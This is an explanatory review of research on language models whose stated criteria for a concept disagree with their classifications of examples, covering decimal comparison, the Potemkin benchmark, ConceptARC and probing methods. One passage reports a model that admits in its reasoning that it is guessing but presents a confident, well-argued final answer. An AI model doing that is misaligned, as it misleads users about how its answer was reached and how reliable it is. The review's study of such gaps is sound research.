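# When Language Models Explain a Concept Correctly but Classify Its Examples Wrongly, and the Reverse

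## What does it mean for explanation and classification to disagree?

A large language model can explain a concept by stating its criteria, the conditions that an example must meet. A sonnet, for instance, has fourteen lines and a set rhyme scheme. The model can also classify an example by judging, usually in one word, whether it meets those conditions. Teachers tend to treat either ability in a pupil as fair evidence of the other, but a language model may state the criteria correctly and mislabel the example, or label the example correctly and state the wrong criteria. Researchers disagree about what such a mismatch reveals about the model's inner workings.

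*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports a well-known case in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were asked which is greater, 9.9 or 9.11. Both picked 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave the difference 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 (it is −0.79), and GPT-4o brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet when asked how to compare decimals in general, both models correctly said to align the decimal points and compare digit by digit from the left. Claude Sonnet 4 even used the same pair as its worked example and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

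Zhang offers these replies as illustrations and reports no error rate. The mistake was already known. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) listed GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao among the chatbots that answered the question wrongly, while Baidu's and Tencent's answered it correctly.

### Four combinations and two kinds of explanation

Comparing decimals is a classification task if we treat "larger than" as the concept and a pair of numbers as the example. The explanation and the label can each be right or wrong, so there are four combinations.

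Sometimes a model's explanation and classification are both right. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is asked whether 8.11 or 8.9 is greater. The model rewrites 0.9 as 0.90, compares it with 0.11 and picks 8.9. In other cases, both are wrong. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces a reply in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct notes that 9.11 and 9.8 have the same whole part, observes that 11 is greater than 8, and concludes that 9.11 is larger. The explanation and the label still agree here, because the label follows from the false rule the model stated.

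Explanation and classification disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. In the decimals example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a correct explanation but a wrong label. The reverse, a correct label with a wrong explanation, is harder to notice because the label shows no sign of the error. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, mentions a model that identified a flower's species correctly but misreported the number of petals visible in the picture.

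Schoolchildren do something similar, and in their case the wrong rule is known. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (2013), on a tutoring program for decimals, describes pupils who correctly judge 0.4 to be larger than 0.35 because they treat the decimals like the fractions 1/4 and 1/35. The same reasoning would lead them to choose 9.9 over 9.11, which is also correct, but it fails on 0.45 and 0.3. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of the rule a pupil or a model is using, so the diagnostic test for these pupils uses 24 pairs to separate those who think shorter decimals are larger from those who think longer ones are.

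The word "explanation" also covers two different things. One is a rule explanation, which states the criteria of a concept and makes no claim about the model or its verdicts, as in the general account of how to compare decimals. Anyone can check it against a textbook. If the explanation is right and the label is wrong, we know that the model can produce the correct criteria as text and that those criteria did not determine this label.

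A self-explanation is the model's account of why it gave a particular label. It may also misdescribe what produced the label, even if it cites sound criteria and true facts. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) gives an example from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model admits in its reasoning that it is guessing, then presents a seemingly well-argued case for the guessed option in its final answer. A plausible explanation is therefore a poor guide to how the model reached its label. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), three smaller models (Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Ministral-8B) gave plausible reasons for their toxicity judgements but did not uphold those reasons on a second prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did better.

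A good self-explanation does not show that the model used the rule, and a bad one does not show that the model lacks it, since the same model might state the rule correctly when asked a general question. Claude Sonnet 4's justification for choosing 9.11 does not fit neatly into either case. It began "since 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which is the right comparison but supports the opposite answer.

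### How one set of weights produces both outputs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a piece of a number. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Decimals often break at the point, so 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9".

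*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the decimal error to the model comparing the last tokens, 11 against 9. That may be part of the cause, but it does not explain why only some pairs produce errors. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could get 9.8 and 9.11 wrong but answered correctly on 8.7 and 8.12, even though comparing the last tokens would give the wrong answer for both pairs.

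The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones; a multilayer perceptron then transforms what has collected at each position. Both add their output to the vector already there:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

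This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model on the LLaMA design whose 32 layers read from and write to a stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. Activations are the numbers the layers compute for a given input, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

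After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The program then converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. For a task with a YES or NO answer, the relevant quantity is the logit margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO. If the program picks whichever of the two has the higher score, it answers YES when the margin is above zero and NO when it is below.

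One run of the model yields one new token. A one-word label thus comes from a single position, the last one in the prompt, which is also the only position with access to the whole input. Whatever the model does to apply the criteria must reach that position before the final layer. (The decimal question is slightly awkward in this respect. Both possible answers start with "9" and ".", so a bare numerical reply commits itself only at the third token. Questions with a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem.)

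Writing an explanation takes dozens or hundreds of runs of the model. After each run, the program appends the new token to the text, so the model can draw on everything written so far when it produces the next one. A model that has written "9.90" can use the padded zero in the next step, whereas a model that must name the larger number immediately doesn't have that text to use. Relying on earlier text can also cause errors. If the reply opens with "9.11 is larger", everything after it continues from that claim, and a self-explanation written after a label may be little more than text that fits the label.

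Extra text does not guarantee that a model will apply a rule correctly either. Zhang gave three models multiplication problems with every step of the method spelled out in the prompt, using 20 problems at each level of difficulty. On five-digit numbers, GPT-4o performed 95 to 100% of the steps correctly but reached the correct product in only one of the 20 problems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved all of the five-digit problems but none of the ten-digit ones, where it got nearly every step right and failed at the final addition. A model can combine the steps of a long calculation incorrectly even when the rule is right, so short tasks with simple criteria are better evidence of its grasp of a concept.

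### Tools for looking inside

Behaviour alone rarely shows why an explanation and a label diverge, so researchers also examine activations. Four terms recur in this work.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. The common linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) applies this kind of probe to the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

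AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on where the cut-off lies. Suppose the logit margin is −2 for every sonnet and −6 for every other poem. The model answers NO each time and mislabels all the sonnets, yet the AUC of its margin is 1.

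Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads to "Paris" and a matching prompt about the Colosseum leads to "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to change the answer in that context.

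Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to compute this vector, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needed only one pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate".

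These tools let us say more exactly what it would mean for a model to store a concept "in one place". The phrase has at least three readings, and results that support one may not support the others.

The claim that a model explains and classifies a concept using the same knowledge can mean that both tasks use the same weights. In the loosest sense this is always true, because every output comes from the model's full set of weights. The claim is informative only if some small part of the weights serves both tasks, in which case editing that part should change both the explanation and the label.

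Saying that explanation and classification share a representation can mean that the same pattern of activations carries information about the concept during both tasks. If so, a probe trained during one task should work during the other.

The third reading concerns causes, since a pattern might appear during both tasks but influence only the label. To show that it influences both the label and the explanation, an experimenter has to change the pattern and check that both outputs change. Lincroft and colleagues make the same distinction between what a model represents, which one can learn by reading its activations, and what it uses, which one can learn only by intervening.

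### Four possible accounts

Four accounts could explain why a model states the criteria for a concept correctly and mislabels an example of it.

On the output-fault account, explaining and classifying draw on shared knowledge, and the model reaches the right verdict internally but outputs the wrong answer. A general bias towards NO would be enough to cause this. The account predicts that a probe will recover the correct label from activations on examples the model mislabels, that the logit margin will have a high AUC even where accuracy is poor, and that moving the cut-off away from zero will correct many errors. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind. Small models had to pick the larger of two numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Their written answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%, while linear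 probes on their hidden states did better. However, the probes were trained on correct labels, so they may have learned to do part of the comparison themselves.

According to the separate-representations account, the model learns a concept twice, once for explaining it and once for classifying its examples. For instance, it could learn the rule for comparing decimals from textbooks and the ordering of particular decimals from price lists and sports results, and store the two with little connection between them. Zhang favours a version of this view in which instruction and execution have separate pathways. If the account is correct, probes should transfer poorly between explaining and classifying, and training on one task should barely improve the other. The strongest evidence would be a double dissociation, where one intervention impairs only explaining and another impairs only classifying.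 One such intervention alone would be weaker evidence, because the impaired task may just be more fragile.

On the memorised-text account, a model could explain how to align decimal points without having any procedure for doing it, because sentences about this are common enough to reproduce. If so, probes should fail to recover the correct label on mislabelled examples, and changing the cut-off should not help. The explanations should also get worse when a question departs from familiar phrasing or concerns an altered version of the concept. Claude Sonnet 4's correct worked example does not refute this account, since the pair 9.9 and 9.11 had been circulating in public since 2024 at the latest and the model may have reproduced that example too.

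Putting the correct criteria into the prompt and asking for the label again could, in principle, distinguish the memorised-text account from the separate-representations account. If the part of the model that classifies merely lacked access to the criteria, as the separate-representations account holds, the labels should improve. They should improve little if the model cannot apply the criteria, as the memorised-text account holds.

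The last possibility is that the test produces the mismatch. An ambiguous question, errors in the answer key or a strict scoring rule can make a competent model look inconsistent. The decimal question is ambiguous, as GPT-4o's appeal to software versions suggests, and TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi switched to the right answer once users added "in terms of numerical value". 16x Eval, a software vendor, says that newer models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer correctly because they assume the question is about mathematics, and that they may now be wrong when the user means version numbers. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model's usual reading of the question can change between releases under the same name. If the test is the cause, mismatches should shrink or vanish when the wording, format or scoring changes and the concept stays the same.

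That prediction is less distinctive than it looks. Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare 9.8 and 9.11 in several layouts. The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs with a question-and-answer layout and right in all 1,000 with a plainer layout that ended with "Answer:". It ran at temperature zero, where it always chooses the top-scoring token, so the repetitions add almost nothing and this is in effect one question in two layouts. The result fits an output fault at least as well as a fault in the test, because the layouts do not differ in meaning and a person who understood decimals would give the same answer in both. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* raises the same difficulty for tests of grammar and meaning. The 2025 study found that measuring a model's output probabilities directly may not accurately assess its linguistic competence.

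More than one account can be true of the same model. It might understand decimals but have a biased answer token, and have only memorised the definition of a sonnet. Some results fit more than one account even for a single concept. For example, a probe may find the right label inside a model that gives the wrong answer. An output fault would explain this, but the probe could equally be picking up information that the model uses to explain the concept and not to label examples. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to alter the information the probe found and see whether the explanation or the label changes.

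## How often do models define a concept correctly and misclassify its examples?

Claude Sonnet 4's mistake about 9.9 and 9.11 is a single case. To find out how common such mismatches are, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts. They call a mismatch of this kind a "potemkin", after the empty façades of Potemkin villages. Their main figure for classification, 0.55, is about twice the share of examples the models misclassified, so it should not be read as an error rate. How bad the actual error rate is depends on an assumption about people that the study did not test.

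### The keystone argument

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a good mark on a few exam questions is evidence that a pupil understands a concept. Their reason is that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the error.

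Their formal version runs as follows. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions of it and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives 1 to every string it treats as valid and 0 to the rest:

f: X → {0, 1}

Exactly one interpretation, call it c, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can hold and L the set that language models can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following is true:

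if f is in H, and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches the correct one on all the keystone questions but differs from it somewhere else, and each string where it differs is a potemkin. Keystone questions are a valid test of models if the interpretations possible for models are the same as those possible for people. A single potemkin shows that models can have an interpretation that people can't, and that an exam designed for people can't be trusted for models.

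The argument is valid, but it depends on S being a keystone set for people. In the benchmark, S is a single question asking for a definition, on the stated assumption that people who can clearly define a haiku understand haikus. Many teachers would doubt this, because pupils memorise definitions and then fail to apply them. If even some people do this, their interpretations belong to H, the definition is not a keystone, and a model that behaves the same way has not shown a distinctively non-human kind of misunderstanding.

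The formalism also doesn't allow for slips, so by its standard hardly anyone has the correct interpretation of any concept. A person who knows exactly what a sonnet is but miscounts the lines of one poem has, strictly speaking, an f that differs from c.

### The benchmark and its labels

Twelve of the concepts are literary techniques, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine come from game theory, and 11 are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL (72 billion).

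Each model first defined each concept, and the authors graded the 224 definitions themselves. A definition of the Shakespearean sonnet, for instance, had to give the right rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. The models then classified examples, generated new ones under constraints (for example, a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity"), and edited texts so that they became, or stopped being, instances of the concept.

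The labels for the classification task came from different people in each domain. The authors wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training cutoff. Economics PhD students supplied the game theory examples. In both domains, every concept had five true and five false examples. For the biases, the authors collected 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, judged whether the writer of each post showed each of two biases, and the majority decided the label.

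### What a rate of 0.55 means

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, which works out at 211 of the 224 definitions. The potemkin rate is the error rate on the other tasks, counting only concepts that the model defined correctly. It came to 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. For classification, though, the authors doubled the error rate, so that random guessing would score 1:

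potemkin rate = 2 × share of wrong verdicts

0.55 = 2 × 0.275

The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Since 94.2% of the definitions were correct, roughly one in four classifications combined a correct definition with a wrong label (0.942 × 0.275 = 0.26).

The models failed about 40% of the generation and editing tasks. At least one online critic of the paper has mistakenly halved these figures to 20%. Mancoridis and colleagues state that they doubled only the classification figures, and their numbers support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure rate for generating literary examples is 0.42, with a standard error of 0.14. The model wrote one example for each of the 12 techniques, and five failures out of 12 give exactly those two values. If 0.42 were a doubled rate, the model would have failed 2.5 times out of 12, which is impossible. However, the generation and editing figures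 rest on less varied data than the classification figure. There were only 224 generated examples in all, and game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

Nearly every definition is correct, so the potemkin rate, which counts only correctly defined concepts, is close to an ordinary error rate. The benchmark shows that models often define a concept correctly and still mislabel its examples, but 13 wrong definitions are too few to show whether models classify better when they can define the concept.

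Error rates also vary by domain. Averaged over the seven models, the classification rate was about 0.42 for game theory (a raw error of 21%), 0.55 for literary techniques (27%) and 0.69 for psychological biases (35%). DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the psychological bias examples.

The labels are also least reliable for the biases. In one post shown to the psychologists, a 19-year-old man complains that his girlfriend deflects questions about herself and always turns her phone away from him. He doesn't know what is going on and worries that he isn't good enough for her. I would not expect informed people to agree on whether this is naive cynicism, the habit of attributing other people's behaviour to selfish motives while thinking oneself objective. A model that disagrees with the majority of three psychologists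 may still understand the bias well.

It is hard to say what a right answer would look like for one editing item in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online copy of the benchmark's data. The item includes a post whose writer has baked a cake that her husband won't try. The model must add a line that makes it obvious that the post doesn't show the IKEA effect, which is overvaluing something because one made it. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 describes the effect correctly and identifies the husband's indifference to the cake as the post's subject, but the graders marked its answer wrong, and GPT-4o's too.

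Leaving out the biases lowers the classification rate only to about 0.49, a raw error of roughly 25%, so disputed labels can't account for the whole result.

A more serious problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. To argue that the tasks are not too hard, they give examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they picked those examples for that purpose. Whether an error rate of 27.5% is striking depends on whether people who can define a slant rhyme misjudge 2% of word pairs or 25%. For the biases, they could have estimated human error from how often individual psychologists disagreed with the majority, but they used only the majority verdict.

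One simulation examined whether a correct definition alone is too weak a test of understanding. It required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions. The stricter requirement improved results only modestly. But the bar is high if a model has to get all ten right. A model with 95% accuracy on each question would pass about 60% of the time, and one with 72.5% accuracy would pass about 4% of the time.

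All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. The copy of the data at Stanford AIMS Lab covers 11 models, none from 2026, so the 27.5% is not an estimate for current systems.

### Do models accept their own examples?

A model that misclassifies examples may have a consistent misconception, such as counting any two words that share a vowel as a slant rhyme, or it may apply one standard when writing examples and another when judging them. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each text it had written was an instance of the concept. Other researchers study this kind of agreement as generator-validator consistency.

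The incoherence score is the share of these texts where the model's classification contradicts what it was asked to write, again doubled so that 1 means chance. The table shows this score alongside the classification results for the original seven models.

| Model | Classification potemkin rate | Examples misclassified | Incoherence score | Own texts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.64 | 32% |
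| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.19 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.04 | 2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 misclassified almost the same share of the benchmark's examples, but GPT-4o contradicted itself about seven times as often. If conflicting notions of a concept were the main cause of misclassification, we would expect the models with the most errors to contradict themselves the most, but Qwen2-VL has the highest misclassification rate and one of the lower incoherence scores.

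Many errors combined with a low incoherence score suggest that a model has a consistent misconception. Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1 seem to judge examples by the same standard they use to write them, but that standard differs from the one behind the benchmark's labels. The most extreme case is DeepSeek-R1 on the biases, where it contradicted none of its own texts but disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of the Reddit judgements.

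This is only suggestive, because the texts that models write for themselves are much easier to classify. Many of the samples at Stanford AIMS Lab contain the answer. Gemini 2.0 opens one by calling it a non-example of the spotlight effect and then explains at length why, so a model could classify it correctly by reading the label. In another, Gemini 2.0 makes up a story about a hiring manager with "Demanding Bias", which is not among the paper's 32 concepts, and then accepts the story as a true instance. The dataset marks this as correct, but that shows little more than that Gemini's two answers agree.

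High scores are also ambiguous. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but their test measures only outputs. A model that always answers YES would accept all five of its examples and all five of its non-examples, so it would contradict itself half the time and score exactly 1, whatever it knows about the concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.04) and GPT-4o (0.88) both scored close to 1 on game theory.

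GPT-4o was asked to write a non-example of iterated dominance, a method of simplifying a game by repeatedly removing strategies that are always worse than another. It produced a game in which neither player has such a strategy, correctly explained why the method does not apply, and called the game a non-example. When it saw this text again, it classified the game as an example. GPT-4o may have two incompatible notions of iterated dominance, but a general tendency to answer YES would explain the error equally well.

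A contradiction can also arise when a model writes a bad example and then correctly rejects it. In the paper's opening illustration, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly classifies the word as non-rhyming. Its explanation and classification agree, so the error looks more like a failure to produce a rhyme than a conflict between two ideas of rhyme.

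### Tests in which the model writes the questions

Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test that needs no human labels for the new questions. The model first answers a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. If it answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades each answer in a separate query. It also grades a version of each answer that it has rewritten to include a subtle error, which helps detect a grader that approves everything. Every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate across nine models was 0.62. This rate is again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

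The paper describes this as a lower bound on the true rate. It argues that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong, and either error reveals a misunderstanding. Wrong answers that the grader accepts aren't counted, so the true rate can only be higher.

The trouble is that two steps can go wrong and the procedure adds their errors together. Suppose the model answers wrongly with probability a and grades wrongly with probability g, and that the two are independent. It will reject its own answer whenever exactly one of the steps fails:

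P(rejection) = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g

If a and g are both 0.19, this comes to 0.31. A model that gets 19% of questions wrong could therefore produce the observed 31%, so this figure is not a lower bound on how often the model gets a question wrong. Doubling it to 62% would put it even further above that model's error rate.

The argument does not apply to the altered answers either. The model may approve one of these because the alteration left it correct. The prompt tells the grader to accept only answers whose reasoning is also completely correct, so a grader may reject a right answer over one imprecise step.

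Some of the errors may have little to do with concepts. In the paper's printed example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marks the answer as wrong. Someone who knows what a third cousin is could lose count of the generations in the same way.

The automatic test's results also fit poorly with the incoherence scores. Gemini 2.0 rarely contradicted itself about its own examples (0.09) but had the highest rate on the automatic test (0.86). Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself often (0.61) but had the lowest rate (0.36). If both tests measured conflicting notions of a concept, they should rank the models in a similar order.

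*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1-preview and a 405-billion-parameter Llama to write long explanations of 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects. Each model turned its explanations into multiple-choice questions with an answer key, paraphrased every question three times, and then answered them all without access to the explanations. The models did worse on these questions than on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark from which the subjects came, and the drop was larger in subjects where they had done well on MMLU-Pro, such as biology and psychology. The paper interprets this as a gap between explaining a concept and comprehending it.

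But the model wrote the answer key, and if the key is wrong, a right answer counts as an error. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro argue that such flaws don't matter, since the explanation, the questions and the answers all come from the same internal knowledge. On that argument, the test would measure self-consistency, not whether the model can apply a correct explanation. The questions can also be vague. One asks for the key characteristics of graph theory and offers ten options, five of them correct according to the key. One of those five is that the field originated with Euler's solution to the Königsberg bridge problem, which is true, but it's debatable whether it is a characteristic of graph theory. GPT-4o selected it and matched the key, though leaving it out would have been just as reasonable.

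The models' answers were also fairly stable. Average consistency scores ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 means identical answers to a question and its paraphrases. Errors that recur across three paraphrases are unlikely to be random, but they could come from either a consistent misconception or a faulty answer key. The paper suggests that the test could replace a conventional benchmark, but its results correlate with MMLU-Pro at only r = 0.361, so one score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

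### Grading the reasoning and the answer separately

The tests described so far compare an explanation with answers the model gives in separate queries. Other researchers collect the reasoning and the answer together and grade each on its own, which shows more directly whether a model had the right criteria when it answered wrongly.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, could tell correct definitions from false ones, but not whether they could classify examples. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each, either by deleting a qualifying phrase or by swapping in related but incorrect words. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2 rejected 96.2% of the false definitions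 but also 83.7% of the correct ones. Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions and 37.0% of the false ones. Averaged over correct and false definitions, accuracy was 56% for GPT-5.2 and 69% for Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

The paper attributes this result to a superficial grasp of terminology, but the prompt may be partly responsible. The model is asked whether "this technical definition" is correct, but the prompt as printed has a slot only for the definition, not the term. Unless the inserted text named the term, the model had to judge a phrase about a variable that defines the structure of a neural network without knowing that the phrase was meant to define "hyperparameter". In that case, it would be reasonable for the model to reject the definition.

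Ejaz and colleagues hand-graded the explanations in 200 responses per model. In 62% of the sampled cases where GPT-5.2 rejected a correct definition with its reasoning mode on, its criticism was accurate but held the definition to a stricter standard than the official one. Opus 4.6 had noticed or engaged with the flaw in 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted a false definition.

"Demand paging", for example, means moving pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. The false version left out "to main storage". Opus 4.6 marked it correct, although its own explanation described the pages as going into main memory, so the model could evidently supply the missing criterion. This resembles the mismatch in the Potemkin study, but a human reader might also fill in an obvious gap and call the definition correct. There is again no human baseline.

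Puzzles have an advantage over definitions because the model must work out the rule and can't recite it from a textbook. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the rule and the finished grid on 480 test items, and graded the rules by hand.

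When the models received the grids as images, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The figures were 40.0% and 29.2% for o3, 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. At least part of the cause is that the models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, so they had the right criteria but the wrong facts about the example. Some errors in the Potemkin benchmark may have a similar cause. To classify a haiku, a model must count syllables, and its tokens do not mark where syllables begin and end.

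When the models received the grids as numbers, they often showed the opposite mismatch, giving a correct grid with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern. o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the items, slightly more than the 73% for people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with such a rule. The share was also about 27% for Gemini and about 19% for Claude. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle, but Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

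For people, the share was about 7%. This is one of the few human comparisons in this area, but it is incomplete because another 19% or so of the correct human answers came without a rule that the researchers could classify. If all of those answers were based on poor rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also worked from pictures, whereas the models received colours as numbers, which makes it easier to use shortcuts based on numerical order.

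*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a higher rate of mismatch on ConceptARC. One model attempted 160 tasks three times each, and another judged its reasoning without regard to the answer. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, the reasoning was sound and the answer wrong, or the reverse. This figure isn't comparable with the 27.5% from the Potemkin benchmark because it combines both directions. It also includes any mistakes by the judge, which could be frequent, given that the human graders in the study by Beger and colleagues agreed on only 84.8% of the rules.

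More recent models still apply rules unevenly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B had the best overall accuracy, solving 63.5% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The gap arises because models often transform one grid correctly and fail on another that follows the same rule. The study did not grade stated rules, so its results don't show whether the models could have stated the right rule when they failed.

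## When the label is right, can the model say what it was based on?

A model that states an unintended rule for a ConceptARC puzzle may still have accurately explained how it answered. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the worked examples, but Gemini's answer for the new grid was wrong. If Gemini followed its own rule, its explanation was accurate about how it had answered, even though it got the concept wrong.

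Whether a stated rule is accurate depends on whether we want it to match the concept's criteria, the model's behaviour, or the computation that produced the label. A rule matches the model's behaviour if it predicts the labels the model gives to new examples, including the wrong ones. We can't check whether it matches the computation without examining activations. Even a rule that predicts every label may misdescribe the computation, because different methods can produce the same labels.

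Beger and colleagues compared the models' rules with their grids and found that the grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is some evidence that the rules match behaviour, but each rule came in the same reply as its grid, so the model may have written one to fit the other. The rules also varied between runs. When each model attempted a set of 48 puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or incorrect) every time in only 54 to 56% of cases. A model may therefore have no single rule to report for a given puzzle.

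### Rules that a model follows but cannot state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether the rules a model states match its behaviour. They did most of the work by June 2023 with GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful. They wrote 29 kinds of simple rule for labelling strings of five words, such as labelling a string True if it contains the word "lizard" or if it includes a digit. They gave the model a list of labelled strings and asked it to label a new one. In a separate prompt, they showed it labelled strings again and asked it to identify the rule, either by choosing between two descriptions or by writing its own.

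To mark these answers, Sherburn and colleagues first had to know which rule the model was following. Correct labels on ordinary strings aren't enough to show this. If every string with "dog" in it is True, for example, the examples don't show whether "DOG" counts. The researchers therefore altered the strings in 15 ways, such as replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato", misspelling "receive" or splitting "frog" into "fro g". A model that still labels the strings as the rule requires is probably following something close to it. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't prove this. A model whose rule was "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" would pass a test for "contains 'lizard'" unless one of the strings included "zyrpluk".

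The table gives results for models that saw 64 labelled strings in the prompt and had no extra training. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. Chance is 50% in every column except the last, where it is about zero.

| Model | Labelling ordinary strings | Labelling altered strings | Choosing between two rules | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |
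| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| Babbage | 91.7% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 0% |
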